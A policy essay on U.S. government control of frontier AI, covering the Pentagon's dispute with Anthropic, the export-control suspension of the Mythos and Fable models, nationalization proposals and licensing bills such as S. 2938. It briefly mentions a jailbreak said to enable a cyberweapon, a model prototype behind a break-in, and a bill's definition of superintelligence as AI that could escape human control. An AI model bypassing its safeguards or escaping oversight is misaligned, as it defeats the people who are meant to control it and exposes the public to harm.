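In early 2026 the Pentagon used its power as a customer to pressure Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In February, according to a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the DPA to make the company drop its safeguards. It also threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label agencies use to keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the DPA is for products needed for national defense.

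Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to fill government orders first for something it already sells. It is doubtful that the government can also use Title I to force the company to build a different version. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

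Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every developer that updates its models has that ability, so the reasoning could apply to the whole industry. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

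The dispute also led two prominent executives to talk about nationalization. At the end of February, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered questions on X about OpenAI's new Pentagon contract. He wrote that he had long thought artificial general intelligence might be better as a government project, but that he did not think nationalization very likely on the current path. In early March, Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces, told a conference in Washington that the industry would bring nationalization on itself if it took away white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. Neither man was proposing a law on the 1946 model, and Karp was mostly warning his peers to cooperate.

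### The June order and the ban on Fable

The administration's attitude to safety changed after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that set up a broader framework for federal agencies to examine advanced models before release. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the order his second administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance to that date. The National Security Agency would lead evaluation of offensive cyber capabilities. Participation was voluntary, and the White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's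 *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

Ten days later, on June 12, the government sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about Mythos 5 and a related model on general release, Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company then needed a license to export or transfer either model, including to its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

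Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, Reuters reported. The immediate cause was a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow technique that exposed minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

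The legal basis was uncertain because it is not clear that Commerce was regulating an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might control:

- **The weights.** They are plainly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect foreign employees and hardly any customers.
- **Dangerous answers.** The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify.
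- **Access to the running model.** Commerce needed this one for a complete ban, and it has the weakest support. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, because the controls had not traditionally covered it.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also finds that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet the order covered all foreign nationals. It adds that a user who gets answers from the model never sees the weights, and that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that rivals can train their own models on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. But the rules exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously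 reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23.

Commerce first authorized release to specific trusted partners, and on June 30, after the models had been offline for 18 days, Anthropic restored public access to Fable. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

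*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes the order as a de facto licensing regime with no due process for the company. The description is fair, but the regime was narrower than it looked. Export law affected American users only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company that checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and published weights would generally have been exempt. The order resembles the export licensing in the 1946 Act, though the order's authority came from trade law.

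### The voluntary framework and the September accord

On August 4 the White House reviewed a draft of its testing framework with several major technology companies. Those attending agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The White House said it had no plans to publish the details, which only potential participants would know (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which tests a model has to pass or what happens if it fails. Rasser (2026) complained in July, in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, that the country had neither a standard process for evaluating frontier models nor proportionate remedies. The framework only partly fills those gaps because it is secret and voluntary.

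The companies made a more public promise on September 29, when Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company would adopt "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about 10 people would oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

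The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The external audits might still reveal weak controls that a company would rather not discuss. But a bad report would go to the company's own board, and no official would gain the power to stop a release. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

### What only Congress could supply

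Four things that matter to a law on the 1946 model are missing from the existing powers:

- Ownership of models or data centers. The requisition title of the DPA is gone, and section 606(c) would at best give the president control of some equipment during an emergency.
- A license that binds every developer, whether or not it sells abroad or takes federal money. An agency that tried to build one from older statutes would risk losing under the major questions doctrine, by which courts demand clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Even the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from 2026, relies on audits and transparency.
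- Secrecy for AI research that private people do with their own money. Restricted Data covers only nuclear subjects, and export controls generally exempt what researchers have published.
- A procedure for the companies affected, with a published standard, a chance to see and answer the evidence, and an appeal. The 1946 Act at least let owners sue for more money when the government took their property. Anthropic got a letter on a Friday evening.

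## Government ownership of AI companies or models

No current law lets the government force a developer to hand over a frontier model or the company behind it. People who want such a law usually call it nationalization, a word that "can obscure as much as it clarifies", according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* They use it for at least four arrangements:

- The government owns the models. Companies train and run them, but the weights belong to the state, as plutonium did under the 1946 Act.
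- The government owns the companies, along with their equipment, contracts and debts.
- The government owns shares in companies that stay partly private, and votes those shares.
- The government pays for an AI program and hires contractors to run it, while other developers carry on as before.

The 1946 Act left contractors such as Union Carbide under private ownership. A bill that transferred OpenAI or Anthropic to the government would therefore go further than the Act.

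### Owning the models

Charles Jennings, a former technology chief executive, made the proposal closest to the 1946 Act. In Politico in 2023, he called for nationalizing key parts of AI under a "Humane AI Commission" modeled loosely on the Atomic Energy Commission, according to Ufberg's Fast Company report *What AI nationalization could really look like*.

The AEC appeals to people like Jennings because it had control without building or running most of the plants itself. *ML should belong to governments like nuclear fission and fusion* (Tanglao, 2024) quotes the writer Alexander Hartley, who takes up Jennings's comparison and describes the government as "owner, not operator". Hartley says that Westinghouse built and ran nuclear power plants, but the AEC controlled the core and so had all the leverage. He dates this arrangement to 1946, but it fits the years from 1954 to 1964 better, when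 the government lent fuel to privately owned reactors. The 1954 Act is therefore probably a better model for getting that kind of leverage over AI.

Lending chips to approved developers would resemble lending nuclear fuel more closely than government ownership of model weights would. Unlike model weights, a chip can be in only one place at a time, and the government could demand it back.

Frontier models also depreciate within months, when newer ones appear (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*). A law that transferred only today's models would soon leave the government with obsolete software. To avoid this, the law would have to cover future models too, just as the 1946 Act covered fissionable material that did not exist yet. But a company that knows the state will own its next model has little reason to pay for training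 it. The developers would become government contractors, which some advocates might welcome. The government would then have to pay for every future training run, as well as compensation for the existing models.

Hartley also asks whether private companies should hold any patents on AI. The 1946 Act set a precedent by banning some nuclear patents, but a ban on AI patents would have a much smaller effect. A company can keep its weights and training methods secret without a patent, and it would still have the weights if a law canceled its patents.

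By June 2026 Jennings had changed his proposal, telling Ufberg that he wanted a system like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines. Companies would keep building, owning and selling their models, but would have to convince a group of experts that the most powerful ones were safe before releasing them. Jennings still compares AI to the atomic bomb as a radically new technology.

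### Buying the companies

Anthropic's stock market listing gives an idea of what it would cost to buy one AI company outright. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on November 19, 2026, and they closed 17% higher that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. By December 4 the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. That implies a value of about $2.2 trillion, eleven times the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress spends each year on research and development of every kind. Several other companies would still be training frontier models after the purchase.

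The price is also unstable. Within a week of the listing, the shares had dropped below $83, so the company's market value moved by nearly $700 billion in about two weeks. The Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes, so a drafter would have to choose a valuation date, and a serious bill would itself move the price.

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, told Ufberg that buying the companies was implausible, both because of their price and because the government would probably damage what it was trying to control. The second problem seems worse for AI companies than it was for the plants of 1946, because a uranium plant made the same product whoever owned it. Much of the $2.2 trillion reflects profits investors expect Anthropic to make, and a government that bought the company to slow it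 down would be paying for profits it did not intend to earn.

Schneier and Sanders would avoid the price by waiting for the companies to fail. Bruce Schneier is a security expert, and his coauthor is the data scientist Nathan Sanders (not Senator Bernie Sanders, whose own plan is very different). They doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic can make lasting profits, because training is expensive, the best models perform much alike, and competitors a few months behind give theirs away. If the stock market came to the same conclusion, they would turn both companies into government agencies and split the work in two:

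1. Research and development of new models would go to public institutions similar to the national laboratories, under the oversight of Congress.
2. Running the models for users would become a utility like water or electricity, with local or regional owners and strict rules on fees.

Pay would fall to civil-service levels, and employees who objected could leave. The public models would carry no advertising and be trained only on properly licensed data. Like the 1946 Act, the plan would put a whole technology under public ownership, but its two proponents do not invoke the Act, and their model for operations is the power company. They also leave the drafter to choose between civil-service staffing and the arrangement at the national laboratories, which are run by private contractors who are not on civil-service pay.

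When the U.S. government rescued General Motors in 2009, the Treasury took about 61% of the company through its bankruptcy, and it sold its last shares in 2013. General Motors' factories still worked after the crash, but an AI company's main assets are its models, which become outdated within months, and its researchers, who can resign. If Schneier and Sanders are right about the economics, a government that waited for a collapse would get relatively little for its money, especially if it then cut the researchers' pay. The question is hypothetical for now, at least for Anthropic, which is valued at $2.2 trillion.

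The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants AI companies nationalized now. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted with. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who in September put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and Jacob Coxon, who announced that he had quit Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Ackerman argues that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building something that could cause extinction or exaggerating its power to attract investors.

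Ackerman also attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. He treats the threshold as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. His point about outsiders is better, but it supports inspections at least as much as ownership. It also leaves open who would run the laboratories and decide on releases under government ownership, and an official could be as secretive about a dangerous model as a chief executive.

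### Half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has the most detailed ownership plan. On June 18, 2026, he released a bill for a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in stock, that would give the public half of each company. His office estimated the shares' value at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill's findings cite state funds in Alaska and Texas as precedents. The bill only resembles the 1946 Act, though closely in some respects.

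The companies would pay in newly issued shares. In an example from American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would issue 100 more and give them to the Treasury, halving each existing shareholder's percentage. An investor whose Anthropic stock was worth $120,000 at the December price would then have stock worth about $60,000, assuming the company's total value did not change. The fund would receive shares worth about $1.1 trillion without paying anything.

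The tax would apply again whenever a company issued more stock, including stock for employees. A developer that sold ten shares to pay for a data center would also have to give the fund ten. This would keep the public stake at half but make raising money much more expensive for companies that need a lot of it.

The bill covers far more than the frontier developers. Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax applies to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from any of these activities:

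- AI data centers
- chips and other computing equipment for AI
- models trained with at least 10^25 operations
- advanced robotics

Nvidia, like OpenAI, would therefore have to give the fund half its stock. Companies that also have other businesses, such as Google and Microsoft, would first have to split off their AI business, and the fund would take half of only that part. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, they would have 90 days to split it off. That deadline looks unrealistic for companies that use AI throughout their other products.

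An "Independent Commission for Democratic AI" within the Treasury would manage the fund and vote the shares. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same grounds that applied to the AEC's commissioners in 1946. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own stock in the companies or have worked for one in the previous two years. The president would have to choose four members from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the Speaker of the House. Sanders's office describes the names as bipartisan, but when one party controls both chambers, its leaders would draw up every list. The bill requires them to consult the other party's senior committee members on only five of the seven.

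The companies' own staff would still do the work. Sanders wants the public to have a say through its votes and its directors, and his op-ed on his Senate office's website, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, promises "equal representation on each company's board". The bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. With half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needs a majority, but could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. In practice some shareholders never vote, so the fund would usually win. The Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed supports the bill but would go further. *First, Do No Harm* (2026), published by his campaign, Abdul for Senate, proposes that the public appoint or elect a bare majority of each frontier company's directors.

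Neither version would clearly give the public control over the release of a dangerous model. A chief executive can release a model without asking the board, unless the board has reserved that decision for itself. The public directors would first have to persuade the board to adopt such a rule, and with exactly half the seats they could block a new policy more easily than pass one. If the board did adopt it, they could stop a release by refusing to approve it.

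Another clause would make it hard to slow down the whole industry. The commission could not use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates "the competitive conduct of such companies". The clause is meant to prevent a cartel, but a joint pause in training is also coordination. If the commission held back OpenAI, it might have to avoid asking the same of Anthropic for the same reason. Sanders has said that people need the ability to slow AI down, and in September he took a more direct approach, announcing separate legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and renewing his call for a pause on advanced development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

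The fund could also run short of cash for its payments. It would pay out 5% of its market value each year, which on $7 trillion comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for everyone in the country. The payments could not require it to sell shares, so the cash would have to come from dividends or some other source, and a company that spends all its money on training has none left for dividends. Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the government. The government would lose no investment of its own, but the public would get smaller checks.

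Nathan Sanders and Schneier, in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), reject the plan mainly because owning stock would give the government a reason to want the companies to make more money. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, that part of the fund would double in value, so its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, which they think has discouraged the Norwegian government from acting on climate change. The bill partly addresses this objection by directing the commission to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and by protecting directors from lawsuits when they put those goals ahead of profit. That would help with shareholders who sue, but probably not with voters, because a commissioner who delayed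 a profitable model for safety reasons would be cutting everyone's annual payment.

In June, Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Public stakes also have support on the right. President Trump floated a "partnership" in which the public would receive pieces of the AI companies, and his administration had already acquired stakes in more than 20 companies in other industries since 2025, according to the Cato Institute (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* reports that Trump, asked about Sanders, said they had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke to Sanders about how the bill compared with OpenAI's own idea for a public wealth fund, according to Fortune (2026). But David Sacks called the bill a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization,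 Ma (2026) writes in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*.

Some of this agreement is about money and has little to do with control. Hammond sees a case for a fund that spreads the profits of powerful AI, but he does not endorse the 50% tax, the votes or the board seats. A fund without votes would not govern AI and would have no real connection to the 1946 Act. Nathan Sanders and Schneier suspect that the billionaires who are open to the idea expect favorable policies worth more than the stock they would give up.

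### Paying contractors

The government could also build its own AI capacity without taking private property. Daniel Poneman, deputy energy secretary from 2009 to 2014, wants to use the Energy Department for this. He thinks the Manhattan Project is a poor model for AI as a whole because the private sector already has the expertise, intellectual property and money. But the department inherited the project's practice of working through contractors, and companies and universities run its 17 national laboratories. The contractors have more than 95,000 employees, and some 14,000 federal officials supervise them, at least in theory, according to Poneman.

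Under Poneman's plan, the government would own the laboratories and their supercomputers, contractors would operate them, and private developers would bring in their own projects and keep the rights to the results. The Idaho National Laboratory already does something similar for competing nuclear reactor designers, using separate teams of scientists to protect each company's secrets. The Department of Energy would decide who could use its machines, and developers would presumably still decide what to release. Poneman cites the 1946 Act only for its tradition of secrecy. He recommends the 1954 Act as the example for a comprehensive law on the use and export of AI.

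Scale is the obvious difficulty, since the Department of Energy's whole science budget was about $8 billion in 2024. The department had traditionally developed its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD had begun announcing new AI chips every year. Poneman accepts that the laboratories would have to adopt technology from industry to keep up. They could still test models and do classified research without training the largest models themselves.

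In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The commission proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act for the supplies they needed. The companies would do the work toward a goal set by the executive branch. The government owned the Manhattan Project's plants, but the recommendation did not call for it to own the AI companies or their models, so the proposal had less in common with the 1946 Act than its name suggests.

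A government that pays for AI does not automatically control it. In March 2026, for example, a developer asked Katherine Mulligan, who heads national security partnerships at OpenAI, whether the company's government contracts would require it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI if OpenAI built one. She said no, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. A bill that relied on contracts would need to specify who gets the model weights and who may refuse a particular use.

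Other advocates of public AI oppose contracting. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want the government to own data centers, train models and hire the staff. They blame outsourcing for high consulting fees, for failures such as the launch of the Affordable Care Act website, and for the government's loss of expertise. They argue that in-house experts would also be better at judging what companies try to sell to the government. Private AI would continue alongside the public version, under rules like those for utilities. Sanders and Schneier favor a similar "public option" and point to Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built on existing public supercomputers. They admit that Apertus does not seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A public option can therefore set an example of openness, but it leaves the most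 dangerous models in private hands.

The plans divide up the three roles as follows.

| Plan | Who owns | Who operates | Who decides | Relation to the 1946 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennings, 2023 | Government, for key parts of AI | Companies | A new commission | Names the AEC |
| Jennings, 2026 | Companies | Companies | Expert reviewers, before release | Now closer to drug approval |
| Senator Sanders | Half public, half private | Companies | Company boards, with public directors | Resembles it |
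| Schneier and Sanders | Government, if the companies fail | Public agencies and utilities | Agencies under Congress | Resembles it |
| Poneman | Government labs; companies keep their technology | Contractors | Energy Department, in its labs | Names it for secrecy |
| US-China Commission | Mainly companies | Companies | Executive branch, through contracts | Names the Manhattan Project |
| Sitaraman and Pascal | Government, beside private AI | Public employees | Government, for its own systems | Resembles it |

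### The AEC's record as an owner

Opponents of nationalization cite the AEC as a cautionary tale. According to a summary by OODA Loop, a technology news site, one opinion article argues that the AEC took over the wartime plants, laboratories and staff, put weapons ahead of electricity, and so deprived consumers of power that could eventually have cost almost nothing.

The last claim is hard to believe. Private companies have been able to build reactors since 1954, and their electricity has never been close to free. The AEC also did some civilian work before 1954. One of its reactors in Idaho produced the first usable nuclear electricity in 1951. Its laboratories, which the Energy Department now has, later did a great deal of good science. Poneman counts 118 Nobel Prizes among scientists associated with the department.

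The complaint that the AEC put weapons first is more serious. It did so, but on the president's orders. A government that owned frontier AI would probably also use it first for what the president considered most urgent. In 2026 that might well mean cyber operations and intelligence, and civilian users would have to wait for whatever computing power was left. The law could reduce this risk by reserving a share of computing power for civilian work, much as the 1946 Act directed the AEC to distribute material for independent research.

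### Innovation and capture

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors free markets, uses "nationalization" for everything from outright government ownership ("hard") to equity stakes and profit sharing ("soft"). He opposes all of it. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, and that public ownership would have officials choose which companies and technical approaches to support.

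The argument is strongest against a state monopoly, which would have no competitors to expose a mistake about the best approach. It is weaker against Senator Sanders's fund, which would make capital more expensive and reduce the value of employees' stock but leave companies competing. It hardly applies to a public option, which adds a competitor. Some proponents see less innovation of this kind as a benefit. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would replace rival training runs with fewer public ones, to save money and energy. Senator Sanders wants the power to slow AI down, so he would not see that effect of his bill as a flaw. The disagreement is about whether AI is dangerous enough to justify the lost innovation, and about how much of a lead China would gain.

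Critics also fear that the companies would come to control the government. According to the American Action Forum, a center-right research group, companies could use the government's place on their boards to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, or to gain an advantage in winning federal contracts. Suppliers might care more about their relationship with the White House than about their products. The group is also skeptical of the clause against coordination, because public directors with identical goals would tend to vote the same way in every company. Antitrust law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competitors for much the same reason.

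Sanders's bill would require the commission to publish all its votes at least four times a year. That would expose some favoritism, but a company could still lobby for protection in private. The bill would also forbid the fund from bailing out failing AI companies. But Congress could lift that ban in a crisis, and it would face intense pressure to do so if millions of people relied on the fund's payments.

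Thierer instead favors broad-based taxes and rules that apply to every industry. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who want far more public AI than he does, also prefer taxes for sharing the wealth, and mention Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax the energy that data centers use. Taxes would raise money without making the government a shareholder. They would replace only the financial part of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, because they would not give the government any say over which models a company trains or releases.

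### A state that misuses AI

The most worrying objection is that the government might misuse AI. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton fears what nationalization would mean under leaders like Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping. Hartley, again quoted by Tanglao, grants that concentrating power over atomic weapons in the executive branch has been terrifically dangerous, but argues that nobody could seriously think the world would be safer if large corporations had owned the bombs and blueprints instead.

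Hartley is probably right about bombs, but AI differs from them in a way that supports Hinton's position. Unlike a bomb, AI can help a president read citizens' messages, pick out critics and decide who gets a benefit, cheaply and every day. As a private company, Anthropic could at least resist the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the government had owned Anthropic, the company could not have refused. Some employees might have resigned or talked to the press, but secrecy rules like those in the 1946 Act could have made talking to the press a crime.

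Ufberg also warns that a federal AI agency could become slow or politicized, that industry could capture it, and that an administration hostile to civil liberties could use it as a weapon. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) gives a similar warning about export controls and restricted releases, which can concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies even when no property changes hands. Government ownership would go much further, because officials could direct the models' use as well as restrict it.

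Proponents reply that power over AI is already concentrated among people nobody elected. Sanders and Schneier consider this AI's most urgent risk, and they trust democratic oversight more than they trust shareholders. Their trust seems reasonable for a well-run agency under an attentive Congress, but much less so if one party controls both Congress and the presidency, because legislators who should investigate abuses may have political reasons to ignore them. Fixed terms and limits on removal give the senator's commission some protection, but a determined president could still fill it with loyal members as terms expired if allies in Congress supplied the names.

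A public option carries less of this danger than a monopoly. Private developers could still refuse a government request, and citizens who distrusted the state's models could use others. But the government could still build a surveillance system on its own computers without any company's help. A law that set up public AI of any kind would therefore need to explicitly forbid particular uses and let people sue when officials broke the rules. The 1946 Act relied mainly on the Joint Committee for outside checks.

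## Licenses and approval before release

A licensing law would leave frontier AI in private hands but let officials decide what its owners may do with it. The strictest kind is approval regulation, which, like American drug law, forbids a company to develop or release a product until a regulator has cleared it. Charles Jennings came to support approval regulation after giving up on nationalizing parts of AI. Bullock writes that in 2026 even senior Trump administration officials were considering a mandatory approval system for frontier models, similar to the one for medicines.

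The 1946 Act combined licensing with a monopoly. The AEC licensed peripheral activities, but only the government could make fissionable material. An equivalent AI law would let companies sell chips or build applications under license, but only the state could train frontier models. None of the main bills goes that far, and most would not even require developers to get a license.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

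Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories. It does not mention the 1946 Act and resembles it mainly in the choice of department.

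The bill covers any AI system that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Because substantial modification counts, a ten-person startup that heavily retrained a frontier model with published weights would have the same duties as OpenAI.

The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution of Congress approving it became law. Agency rules normally take effect unless someone stops them, but the department would need what amounts to a new statute each time it wanted to change the definition.

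Developers would have to participate in the program and, on request, give the department the code, training data, model weights, and details of the architecture and training that it needed for testing. The department could end up holding the weights of every leading American model, which would make it a major target for spies. The bill sets no security standard for the copies and has no rule protecting trade secrets.

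Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying with those duties. The bill has no pass mark, though some press reports described it as requiring developers to pass a test or get the government's approval. The department would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found. The developer could then release the model immediately, even if it did very badly, as long as the developer had taken part and handed over what the department asked for. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, also treats the bill as a rule about disclosure before deployment.

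The bill could become stricter in practice because it never defines "participate". The department might decide that participating includes waiting for the test results, which would delay releases but still not give anyone a veto.

Under the bill, to "deploy" a system means to provide access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore use a model internally, the way OpenAI used the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in, without triggering the ban. MIRI criticizes the bill for this gap and wants developers to disclose information before training a model and before using it internally.

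The bill does slightly better on this than MIRI's criticism suggests. A company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a large training run, and refusing a request for information is a violation whether or not the company releases anything. But no clause requires a developer to announce a new model, so the department would have to know what to ask for. A model built purely for research might also fall outside "interstate or foreign commerce".

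The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. The minimum fine would be about 0.7% of that, which OpenAI could treat as a modest tax on staying out of the program. The ten-person startup would probably be bankrupt within a week or two. The bill sets no maximum, so a large company could pay much more, but it does not specify when the fine should exceed the minimum or who imposes it.

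The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program. Its testers would attack the models with jailbreaks at least as good as those they expected in the real world. They would look for a broad range of incidents, from threats to infrastructure to a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Loss of control includes any case in which a system "deviates from rules" that its designers or operators set, so it would cover many ordinary bugs.

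The most quoted clause concerns artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines roughly as AI that works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and could plausibly modify itself to escape human control. If superintelligence seems likely to arise, the department must propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The clause does not authorize anyone to nationalize anything, and it does not specify whether the state would take the models, the companies or the data centers.

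The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would include recommendations on licensing, certification and the monitoring of AI hardware. Approval regulation could follow if Congress accepted such a plan.

The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. The duties and the ban are in a different section, which has no start or end date. Read literally, that section would forbid all releases in the weeks before the department had set up the program, and again after the program ended. A court would probably avoid this result, but a drafter could fix the problem with one line.

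S. 2938 differs greatly from a licensing monopoly because companies would keep their models, any number could take part, and the department could not turn away a participating developer.

### Counting to 10^26

A common rule of thumb estimates the training compute of a language model as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations to process the text and about four more to work out the adjustment. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those count.)

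Take a model with a trillion parameters, or 10^12, and 16.7 trillion tokens of text:

6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 1.002 × 10^26

That is just over the threshold in S. 2938. If the developer left out 1% of the training text, the total would be about 9.9 × 10^25 and the bill would no longer apply, although users could not tell the two models apart.

Better algorithms cause a larger problem. Suppose that a year later researchers can reach the same ability with half the compute. The new model is just as dangerous as the old one but takes about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, well below the threshold. To cover it, the Energy Department would have to persuade Congress to pass a resolution, and by the time the resolution passed, researchers might have halved the required compute again.

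A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many developers. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross 10^26 operations, including some far behind the leaders. A regulator therefore needs to be able to raise the threshold for models that turn out to be harmless and lower it for new methods that get more capability from less compute. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill allows either change only through Congress.

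### The Center for AI Policy's four permits

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit, published a much stricter model bill on April 9, 2024, for legislators to adapt. The center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued in *Release* (2024) that private AI companies lack the incentives to deal with the risk themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. He approved of most of its aims but disliked much of how it would work.

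The bill would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sort AI systems into four tiers:

- Below 10^24 operations, a developer would normally have no duties.
- From 10^24 operations, it would register its training plan in advance and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of a list of benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training and report it.
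- A "high-concern" system, which has at least one capability that could pose major security risks or is close to the frontier, would need permits.
- An "extremely high-concern" system would face rules that the agency had up to 30 months to write. They would take into account, for example, whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system was safe. Mowshowitz concluded that nobody could meet such criteria at the time, so this tier would amount to a ban.

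A threshold of 10^24 FLOP is low. By the rule above, a model with 70 billion parameters, far smaller than the trillion-parameter example, reaches it after training on 2.4 trillion tokens.

High-concern systems would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights, and deployment. A developer would have to reapply after substantially changing the model or its user base. A panel of three randomly chosen officials would decide each application within 60 days. A company that lost could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Developers of narrow systems, such as those for weather forecasting and fraud detection, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages.

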